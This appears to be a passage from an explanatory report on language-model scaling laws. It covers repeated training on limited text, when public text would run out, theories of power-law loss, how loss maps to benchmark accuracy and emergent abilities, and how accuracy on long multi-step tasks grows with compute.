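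They fitted their formula to four small experiments of their own (two on classifying images, one on simulating a physical flow, one on simple stories) and to five published sets of language-model runs. In each test, they held out either roughly the 10% of runs with the most compute or those with the most unique data, and predicted the results from the remaining runs. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. For the largest-compute runs in Muennighoff's data, its typical error was about 6%, against 8% for Muennighoff's formula and 9% for Chinchilla's. But in the corresponding test on the stories, the only one of their own experiments on language, its typical error was about 18%, against 8% for Muennighoff's.

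Their advice depends on what text costs. In their example with a fixed budget, the best choice when text is free is a model with 5.2 billion parameters, trained for one pass over 320 billion tokens. At a price they associate with licensed text, it is a model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained for 80 passes over 6.3 billion tokens. So when text is scarce, they recommend smaller models and many passes, the opposite of what Lovelace and colleagues recommend.

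Much of the conflict arises because the two laws use different measures of loss. Bryant and Liu use the lowest loss at any point in training, assuming that a developer would stop there, and their overfitting term does not depend on the number of passes. Lovelace and colleagues use the loss at the end of training, which extra passes can raise. The budgets also differ, because in Bryant and Liu's illustration money spent on text reduces what is left for compute. For a developer with a given stock of text, the advice from Lovelace and colleagues is better supported, because they trained the models they recommended, whereas Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants in their illustration by hand.

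The best number of passes also depends on whether the amount of text grows with the model. When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same billion tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to about 4 for one of 2 billion. When they increased the text in step with the model, it stayed near 4 on web text. They also found that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes when training uses up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes when it uses 300. In a theoretical result from *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan et al., 2026), the number of passes that are nearly as useful as fresh text also depends on the size of the dataset. The popular rule of four passes is therefore only a fair average for typical settings.

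### Two tenfold increases in compute on a fixed stock

The constants from Lovelace and colleagues allow a direct comparison. Suppose a developer has 500 million unique tokens and raises compute from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, choosing the best whole number of passes each time. The penalty at 10¹⁹ FLOP, with 667 million parameters and five passes, is

3.271 × 10⁻⁷ × 4^1.675 × (N/U^0.6355)^1.345 = 0.090

| Compute (FLOP) | Unlimited text: parameters | Tokens | Loss | 500 million tokens: parameters | Passes | Loss |
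|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 28 million | 0.59 billion | 3.986 | 33 million | 1 | 3.990 |
| 10¹⁸ | 109 million | 1.5 billion | 3.270 | 111 million | 3 | 3.272 |
| 10¹⁹ | 423 million | 3.9 billion | 2.792 | 667 million | 5 | 2.895 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.72 with both unlimited text and the fixed stock, so the shortage has no noticeable effect. The second lowers it by 0.48 with unlimited text and by 0.38 with the fixed stock. With unlimited text, 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would have been enough to match the fixed-stock loss, so the shortage wastes a little under half of the compute.

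The fitted law predicts that the gains then stop almost at once, with a best loss of 2.915 at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, slightly worse than at 10¹⁹. In the models that Lovelace and colleagues trained, loss still fell over that doubling, from 2.917 to 2.875, but this was only about 40% of the improvement the law gives for the same doubling with unlimited text. Chai and Xiong put the turning point for 500 million tokens earlier, at 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, in models trained without weight decay (a setting that limits overfitting).

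Extrapolating these results to the largest models is risky. The one-constant and four-constant penalties both fit the small runs well, but they diverge for a model with 15 trillion parameters and 300 trillion unique tokens. For a second pass over the data, the one-constant penalty adds 0.001 to the predicted loss, and the four-constant penalty adds 0.073. An addition of 0.001 would hardly matter, but 0.073 is more than the entire reducible loss that remains at 10²⁶ FLOP under the corrected Chinchilla formula.

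### Getting more out of the same text

The turning point moves when developers change how they train. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which discourages memorising. Kim and colleagues fixed the text at 200 million tokens, set no limit on compute, and found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With standard settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. With the stronger setting, loss fell steadily as models grew:

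loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions

Under this formula, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss is within 0.04 of an infinitely large model's. Strong weight decay keeps extra compute from making results worse, but increasing model size soon brings little further benefit.

Kim and colleagues got better results by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. They estimate that an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models would reach a loss of 3.27. Increasing both the number of models and their size would match what the standard method could achieve with 5.17 times as much text. Both figures are limits extrapolated from experiments with very little text.

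Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay at ten times the standard setting cut their one-constant penalty by about 70% but raised the loss when there was enough text to train in a single pass. It helped only when compute was high relative to text. With 500 million tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, it lowered perplexity from 18.2 to 16.6.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second training task, predicting the next token with some of the earlier tokens blanked out. This lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, beyond what strong weight decay had achieved. They estimate that 1.3 times as much unique text would give the same gain.

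Synthetic data, meaning text written by models, might enlarge the stock of training text. The closest controlled evidence comes from distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of an existing one. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into a single model of 300 million parameters, which kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Even a student model the same size as its only teacher outperformed it. Since no new human text was added, the gain must have come from better use of the original 200 million tokens. This is encouraging, but it leaves open whether synthetic text can supply knowledge that the original text lacks.

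Other kinds of human data can help too. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into the training text could help as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests in ordinary language.

### When public text would run out

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (June 2024), the most recent full estimate, puts the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure excludes low-quality text and already includes the gains from training on the same text several times, so adding them again would count them twice. Epoch gave an 80% chance that developers would fully use the stock between 2026 and 2032. The full stock would be enough for a compute-optimal training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a scale Epoch expected developers to reach in 2028.

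Running out of fresh text would not stop progress immediately, because developers could still train larger models on the same text. Epoch estimates that this could improve models by up to as much as 100 times more compute would, before gains level off. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a similar answer. When compute is split optimally between model size and training text, finite text accounts for 49% of the reducible loss and finite model size for the rest. An infinitely large model would eliminate the loss due to model size, which would match the gain from about 56 times more compute.

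If the need for text doubles every year, each doubling of the usable stock delays the date it runs out by one year. A stock of 100 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion would bring that date forward by about a year and a half, and 1,000 trillion would delay it by slightly more than that. Training small models on extra text, which makes them cheaper to run, also uses up the stock sooner. Epoch calculated that using five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter would exhaust the stock by 2027, and using a hundred times would have exhausted it by 2025. Slower growth in compute would delay the date, while publishers closing their sites to AI developers would bring it forward.

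Better use of text could matter as much as any of these. The 1.3-fold gain that Xu and colleagues measured would add about five months, and the 5.17-fold gain from Kim and colleagues more than two years, if either held at a million times the scale. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects that synthetic data, together with images, video and other non-text data, can overcome the shortage, even for training runs with 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing. Epoch was more cautious in its 2024 estimate about synthetic data, which by then had reliably improved models only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

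## Theories of why loss follows a power law

The cause of the power law partly determines whether it will hold at larger compute budgets than researchers have tried. The main theories trace it to the geometry of the data, the frequencies of the skills that prediction requires, or the limited space a model has to store what it has learned. Each explains why loss might fall as a power law, but none derives the compute exponent of a large language model.

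### Approximating a smooth function

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat prediction as fitting a curve through points. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which is a point in a high-dimensional space. They suppose that these points lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions, d, called the data manifold, and that the right prediction changes smoothly across it. The network in effect divides the surface into small cells and approximates the right prediction in each cell with a linear function. More parameters allow smaller cells.

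If there are N cells of side s, then N = s^(−d), so s = N^(−1/d). A flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², and cross-entropy loss grows with the square of the miss. This gives

reducible loss ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

Halving the side of the cells takes 2^d times as many parameters, so data with many dimensions have a small exponent.

The prediction held when Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs. It held only loosely for language. Kaplan's 2020 exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, but the activations of a small GPT-2 model had more than 90. This is consistent with the theory, because 4/d is the minimum exponent and unusually simple functions can have a higher one. But the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.35, from a fit that includes a floor on the loss, implies only about 12 dimensions, so the minimum is too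 far below the measured exponent to be of much use for language.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to training data. As the dataset size D grows, the distance from a new point to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the data exponent also falls as the dimension d rises. In the paper's image experiments, adding noise or switching datasets changed this exponent considerably, while merging the categories into broader ones did not. The paper also found that when data are plentiful for the size of the model, the remaining data-related error comes from chance variation in the sample and shrinks as 1/D whatever the data look like.

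Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that the theory applies to text, since tokens are discrete and have no obvious manifold. The objection isn't decisive, because Sharma and Kaplan looked for the manifold in the network's activations, which are continuous.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies a learner that memorises the label of every item it sees and errs only on new items. If items are ranked from most to least common and their frequency falls as a power of their rank, the error falls as a power of the number of examples. Other distributions give other curves, such as an exponential fall in error when there is a fixed number of equally common items.

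Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the idea to skills, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a fact. Suppose a model either has a skill or lacks it, learns the commonest first, and pays the same penalty whenever it needs a skill it lacks. Let the share of tokens that need the skill of rank k be proportional to k^(−(1+α)). After the model has learned n skills, the reducible loss comes from all the rarer ones:

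reducible loss ∝ Σ k^(−(1+α)) over k > n ≈ ∫ k^(−(1+α)) dk from n to ∞ = n^(−α)/α

The tail of a power law is another power law. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). If the model also needs a minimum number of examples of each skill, the number of skills it can learn from D tokens grows roughly as D^(1/(1+α)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). Splitting compute so that neither parameters nor text alone limits the model gives a compute exponent of α/(2+α).

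With α set to 0.348, the value measured in the corrected Chinchilla fit, these formulas give a data exponent of 0.26, whereas the fit has 0.37. They also give a compute exponent of 0.148 instead of 0.178, so a tenfold increase in compute would remove 29% of the reducible loss instead of 34%. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The Domino model, one of the paper's alternatives, makes the two exponents equal, which is closer to the Chinchilla values.

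Michaud's team first tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly at about the predicted rate. For language, the team grouped 10,000 tokens by which changes to a small model's parameters would improve their prediction, and treated each group as a skill. Group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08. The team put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, so the result only weakly supports the theory. Predictions for most tokens also improved over several model sizes instead of all at once, so either most predictions draw on many skills or the skills aren't discrete.

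Under this theory, Altman's logarithm would be exact if a skill's frequency were inversely proportional to its rank (α = 0). With K skills in all, the tail would be ln K − ln n, and loss would fall with the logarithm of compute until all K were learned. Token frequencies come close to this pattern, but the measured loss exponents are well above zero, so if the theory is right, skill frequencies fall faster with rank than token frequencies do.

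### Packing more features than dimensions

A model may instead represent everything, but imperfectly. Transformers store features of text as directions in a space that usually has a few thousand dimensions, a number called the model's width. The vocabulary alone can exceed 50,000 tokens, so the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that this overlap produces the power law.

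When a model represents many features as directions in m dimensions, spread out as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between two directions is about 1/m. Overlap makes one feature partly activate another, and the resulting error grows with the squared overlap. Doubling the width m should therefore halve this part of the loss.

The team tested this on a small network that compresses artificial data and reconstructs it. When the network stored only the most common features, loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the skills theory. When it stored all the features by letting them overlap, loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to its width for several different frequency distributions. In four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the exponent for width was 0.91, close to the predicted 1, and it was 0.88 for the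 Chinchilla models.

This agreement is closer than other theories achieve for language, but it concerns width, while a model's cost depends on its number of parameters. If a model gets wider without getting deeper, its parameters grow roughly as m², and the parameter exponent is 1/2. If depth grows in proportion to width, parameters grow as m³, and the exponent is 1/3. Liu and colleagues have no formula for how loss depends on depth, so they can't derive which way of growing a model is best. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers, so the exponent measured on smaller models may not apply to larger ones.

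*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) generalises this idea, proposing that generic mechanisms determine the exponents, while data and architecture change only the coefficients. It gives an exponent of 1/3 for the loss that comes from imperfect training. If parameters and tokens both had that exponent, the compute exponent would be 1/6. A tenfold increase in compute would then remove 32% of the reducible loss, close to the 34% from the corrected Chinchilla fit.

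### Power-law loss without power laws in the data

In January 2026 Barkeshli's team tested whether loss can follow a power law when the data contain none. They linked 8,192 nodes at random with about 53,000 connections and generated sequences by stepping repeatedly from a node to one of its neighbours, each equally likely. Most nodes have close to 13 neighbours, so no node appears much more often than the rest, and the influence of past steps fades exponentially. When small transformers were trained to predict the next node, their loss still followed a power law.

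The team then trained transformers on sequences progressively closer to real language. The table shows the average exponents for two-layer transformers with the same rules for scaling the initial parameters and learning rates.

| Training sequences | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from the frequencies of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
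| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Educational web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Some power law was to be expected even on the random graph, because counting how often each node follows another gives a reducible loss that falls as 1/D, as in Bahri's sampling regime. The exponent of 0.75 for tokens is surprising, because neither that argument nor a power law in the data explains it. The exponent is also not universal, since it was 0.68 on a graph with 1,000 nodes and the random-graph results depended on careful tuning.

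The experiment weakens the case for explanations based on the statistics of language, because it shows that a power law in loss can arise without a power law in skills or words. The skills theory could still be true of language, but supporting it requires evidence other than the shape of the loss curve.

The statistics of the data still seem to affect the exponent. The parameter exponent fell by half between the token-pair text and the web text, even though both had the same vocabulary and the networks had the same design. That counts against the universality hypothesis, at least for small models.

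A month later, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) made the most specific case that the power law comes from language statistics, in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. Correlations between distant tokens are weaker, so a model needs more text to detect them. The second measurement indicates how much the extra context then helps. From these two measurements, with no constants to adjust, they predicted how loss falls with training data. The prediction closely matched the results for GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia text. It applies only when the amount of training data is what limits the model, so it doesn't give the exponent for parameters or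 compute.

Word frequency may matter less than such correlations. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studied artificial data built by nested rules, somewhat like a grammar. Feature frequencies set the exponent when the task was classification, but did not affect the eventual exponent when the task was predicting the next token.

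### Whether developers can change the exponent

Improving the power law's coefficient lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every compute budget, while raising its exponent helps more as budgets grow. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, making compute twice as effective lowers the reducible loss by 12%. Raising the exponent to 0.20 would be worth a further 2.3-fold increase in compute after a thousandfold increase, and a further 5.5-fold after a millionfold increase.

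New architectures and training methods have mostly improved the coefficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that removing all the algorithmic improvements it studied changed the exponent very little. Training settings may affect the exponent more. In Barkeshli's two-layer models, the parameter exponent on web text was 0.35 with standard scaling rules and 0.50 with the rules used in the table, though the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and context length. Lavie, Levi and Kahn warn in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) that exponents can also depend on how researchers prepare the data.

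Selecting training data is the clearest theoretical route to faster progress. A random new example mostly repeats what a model has already learned, which is one reason progress slows. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, studied data pruning, which means discarding the redundant examples. They solved the problem exactly for a perceptron, a very simple classifier, and found that keeping the hardest examples works best when data is plentiful, but keeping the easiest works better when it is scarce.

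Always keeping the same fraction of the training examples helps only for a while, after which error returns to the original power law. If the developer keeps a smaller fraction as the pool of examples grows, error can fall exponentially with the number kept. Image classifiers trained on the standard datasets SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet showed better than power-law scaling. Most of the ten existing methods tested for ranking examples worked poorly on ImageNet, the largest dataset.

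The exponential gain is relative to the number of examples kept, which determines how much compute training takes. The pool of raw examples has to grow faster than the set kept, so the method saves compute by using more data. That makes it a poor fit for a developer short of fresh text. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) also disputes that pruning by scores can beat the power law. It argues that such methods generally fail when they keep about 30% of the data or less, but the exponential result depends on keeping ever smaller fractions.

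Language-model researchers have since tested data selection at a much larger scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) trained over 500 models on 11 datasets, with budgets from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. It fitted Chinchilla-style power laws and expressed the benefit of better selection as a multiplier on compute. This multiplier would grow with the budget if better selection raised the exponent, and stay constant if it left the exponent unchanged. The main experimental evidence that selection can beat a power law still comes from image classifiers, so a forecast for language models should not assume it.

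### What theory offers a forecaster

Each theory gives a reason to expect smooth progress as long as the same bottleneck limits the model. On a high-dimensional manifold, a modest reduction in cell size takes a huge increase in parameters, so the same trend can hold over many orders of magnitude. In the skills theory, the average loss falls smoothly because each new skill lowers it only slightly.

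The theories also suggest why the curve might bend. Sharma and Kaplan note that very large models might begin to resolve thin extra dimensions of the manifold that smaller models miss. In the skills theory, the exponent would change if the rarest skills followed a different frequency law, and in the superposition theory, it would change if depth replaced width as the bottleneck. None of the theories predicts how much compute it would take to reach such a bend, so they can't rule out one just beyond the largest training runs.

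These theories explain even less about performance on tasks. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a capability by estimating how often it helps to predict the training text. With α at 0.348, a skill ten times rarer than another would take 5.5 times the parameters and ten times the text, or about 55 times the compute. But such a forecast requires a list of the skills a task needs and their frequencies, and the team's method for finding skills was crude and required too much computation to use on large models. Liu's team adds that two models with the same loss may differ in how well they reason or respond to reinforcement learning.

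## Experiments that link loss to performance on tasks

Loss averages a model's errors over all kinds of text, while a benchmark counts how many questions the model gets right. The curve that connects the two is S-shaped. Weak models can only guess, so they score at chance, which is 25% on a test with four options. As predictions improve, scores climb steeply and then level off near 100%, or lower if some of the official answers are wrong. The same smooth fall in loss can therefore make scores stagnate, jump, rise in a straight line or level off, depending on which part of the curve an experiment covers.

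### The S-shaped link

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, describe the curve with a formula that can be written as

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the task loss, which measures only the model's error in predicting the correct answers on the test. The score expected from chance is b, the maximum score is a + b, and k sets how steeply the score rises between them. When L equals L₀, the score is halfway between the two.

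The table shows the results of putting a power law for task loss into this formula, using invented inputs. Task loss starts at 2, of which 0.5 is irreducible, and the other 1.5 shrinks with an exponent of 0.15. The test has four options, the ceiling is 100%, k is 8 and L₀ is 1.

| Compute, as a multiple of the start | Task loss | Fall from the row above | Accuracy | Gain from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
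| 1 | 2.00 | – | 25% | – |
| 10 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 26% | 1 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 34% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 0.22 | 58% | 24 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 80% | 22 |
| 100,000 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 90% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 94% | 4 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss most but adds about one point to the score, while the third lowers the loss half as much and adds 24 points. Between 100 and 10,000 times the starting budget, accuracy rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, as Altman's claim requires. In the last rows accuracy seems to stall, although the loss still follows the same power law.

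Real models fit this pattern on some tests. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. They used these models, plus a larger one of their own, to fit an S-curve between loss and accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions. The curve predicted the accuracy of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models, which they had left out of the fit.

How smoothly loss changed with scale depended on how the team posed the questions. When models answered with only a letter, scale explained 28% of the variation in their loss on the answers. When they instead predicted the full text of the answer without seeing the options, scale explained 68%, but the best model's accuracy dropped from 82% to 58%. When they saw the options and predicted both the letter and the text, scale explained 61%, and the best model's accuracy was 81%.

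The link also depends on the training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mix of text have similar capabilities when they have the same loss, even if their sizes or architectures differ. But the relationship between loss and score varies widely between tasks, and on some tasks a lower loss can bring a lower score. When models are trained on different texts, loss can fail as a basis for comparing them. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text. On a test of conversational questions, which collection seemed to give better scores for a given loss depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code.

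### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, that were absent in small language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they counted an ability as emergent if models scored at chance up to some scale and then well above it. If such jumps were common and real, a smooth law for loss would be of little use for predicting the returns that matter to users.

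Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70% and then to 90%, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 3% and then to 35%. When the three researchers replotted published results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which an underlying score rises exactly with the logarithm of scale, but the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 when that score reaches a pass mark. A jump on a benchmark is therefore compatible with Altman's claim of logarithmic growth.

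Later experiments found jumps in performance that still appear when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. Both measures still improved only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because continuous measures can also stay at the level of guessing. A model that can't tell four options apart may give each about a quarter of the probability until it starts to learn the difference.

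A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists other tasks where changing the measure didn't remove the jump, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet. It also disputes the statistical test for emergence that the 2023 critique used. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would not count as emergence under that test, although most people would call the last step a jump.

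*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same time. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one good at sums longer than those in training and one bad at them. Depending on the seed, performance could improve smoothly with model size or jump suddenly. If only one model is trained at each size, an apparent threshold in compute may therefore be an effect of the random seed.

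The clearest case of progress that a hard test failed to show comes from Delphi, an open suite of models trained with a single recipe on 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every Delphi model below 10²² FLOP scores between 0.5% and 2%, and the largest scores 25.9%. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the test easier by showing the models a worked solution with some of its words blanked out. With half the words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%, and accuracy rose smoothly with compute, so the small models had been improving in a range where the original test was too hard to show it.

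This evidence suggests that chance floors and strict scoring explain many of the reported jumps, and that some models also change abruptly. A flat score is therefore poor evidence that paying for a larger run will achieve nothing.

### Predicting scores from small runs

If the S-curve is stable, a developer should be able to use small models to predict how a large one will score. Bhagia's team tested this with a "ladder" of 16 models that had 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on one to ten times Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. The team first fitted a Chinchilla-style formula to predict task loss from parameters and tokens. It then fitted the S-curve from task loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 versions of the models saved during and after training.

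The targets were a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. Training the larger one took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The ladder of small models used about 1% as much compute as the two targets. On four of the eight tests, the predictions were within about 2 points of the actual scores. For MMLU, the team predicted 51.3% for the larger model, which scored 51.6%. On the other four tests, the average error was 6.9 points. On one of these, a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge, the team predicted 52.7% and the model scored 63.8%. The predicted task loss was too high, and the S-curve gave too low an accuracy for that loss, so both errors lowered the predicted score. The team had also left out two tests on which the small models didn't improve steadily, which makes the record look somewhat better.

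The gain from a larger run matters more to an investor than the level of performance, and the predictions were more accurate for gains, at least on average. Across the eight tests, the average predicted gain from the smaller target to the larger was 1.5 points, and the actual average was almost the same. The predictions were less reliable on individual tests. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, the predicted gain was 0.7 points, but the score fell by 0.8.

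Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. They followed individual questions through each scoring step in five model families, with models of up to 13 billion parameters and up to about 10²³ FLOP of training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total probability of all the listed options reduced that share to 40%. Scoring answers only as right or wrong weakened the relation further.

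Predicting a model's score on a multiple-choice test requires forecasting the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 1% to 2%, so its loss falls. If the probability of one wrong option rises from 0.5% to 3% at the same time, the model now gets the question wrong. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so switching to a continuous measure does not always make performance predictable.

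Researchers at Apple dispense with loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit accuracy directly to compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The team fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted 12 benchmark scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. The errors averaged 2.0 points and ranged from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, two-step methods had errors about three times as large as the direct formula's, even though they often fitted the small models better. By contrast, Bhagia's team had found that on MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of choosing plausible continuations), predicting task loss first worked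 better than predicting accuracy directly.

The direct formula works only for models that already score above chance, so the Apple team fitted it only to scores at least 5 points above guessing. van Adrichem's team avoided this limit by giving models hints. They fitted a single S-curve to both compute and the amount of help, then used it to predict scores without help. The help came from a stronger model that had the solution and influenced the choice of each token. Using only Delphi models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the team predicted the largest model's GSM8K score to within 3 points. An ordinary fit to the same models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when models of up to 10²² FLOP were included.

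| Method | Largest run predicted | Size relative to the largest run fitted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through task loss | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | about 200 times | 4.2 points, average of 8 tests |
| Directly from compute | about 4 × 10²² FLOP | 6.7 times | 2.0 points, average of 12 tests |
| With hints | 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 times | under 3 points, on GSM8K alone |

The direct method's smaller average error is less impressive because, as the table shows, it extrapolated over much shorter distances. The hinted result is sensitive to chance. Its average error over nine choices of fitted models was 3.3 points with several random seeds at most budgets, but 10.2 points with one seed per budget.

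*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) pointed out in May that earlier methods had not been tested on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science. The hint experiments have since begun to fill that gap by testing released model families on competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. Across these families and Delphi, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, an ordinary fit to the two smallest models of a family predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%.

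Selecting only tests that improve smoothly can make prediction look easier than it is. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped, got worse, or changed direction. Some of these scores were probably still near chance because the earlier study's largest models were trained with less than 10²² FLOP, but that can't account for all the irregular results. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, gave a clean trend in one set of experiments and an erratic one in another that used a different architecture and number of answer options.

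Task accuracy is hard to predict from average loss, partly because averaging discards information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to predict a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network beat S-curve formulas based on average loss by 44%. It may be more useful to a developer than a simple law, but it doesn't provide a general rate of return on compute.

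### Small gains that add up over long tasks

All these tests consist of short questions. On a long task, a small improvement at each step can make a much larger difference. If a model completes each step with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The length it completes half the time is therefore

n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.5%, it can complete about 138 steps with the same chance of success. Halving the error rate doubles the length because, for a reliable model, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate.

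If each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate, accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, 99.75% and 99.88%, which looks like stagnation on a short test. But the length of task that the model can complete half the time doubles with each increase, from 69 steps to 138, 277 and 554. Length therefore grows as a power of compute, which is faster than logarithmic growth. This continues only while the error rate keeps falling. If one step in a thousand fails however large the model is, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous, the length can never exceed 693 steps.

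Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived this formula and then measured how many turns models could complete before making a mistake. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest of the seven models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fail that often.

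Larger models lasted considerably longer on this one simple task, and the gains did not appear to shrink with size. The largest model in this part of the study had 32 billion parameters. The team did not fit a scaling law because no model family had more than four sizes, so the exponent is unknown.

The formula's weakest assumption is that p is constant. Sinha's team planted errors in the record of a model's earlier turns and found that the model made more errors when the record contained more of them. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a long but correct record much better than smaller models did, but they still made more errors when the record contained errors. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem.

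Such correlated errors can't shorten the run of steps that the formula counts, because that run ends at the first mistake. The short runs in the experiment must therefore have another cause, such as the growing length of the record. Correlated errors do matter in tasks that can still succeed after a mistake, because they make recovery less likely.

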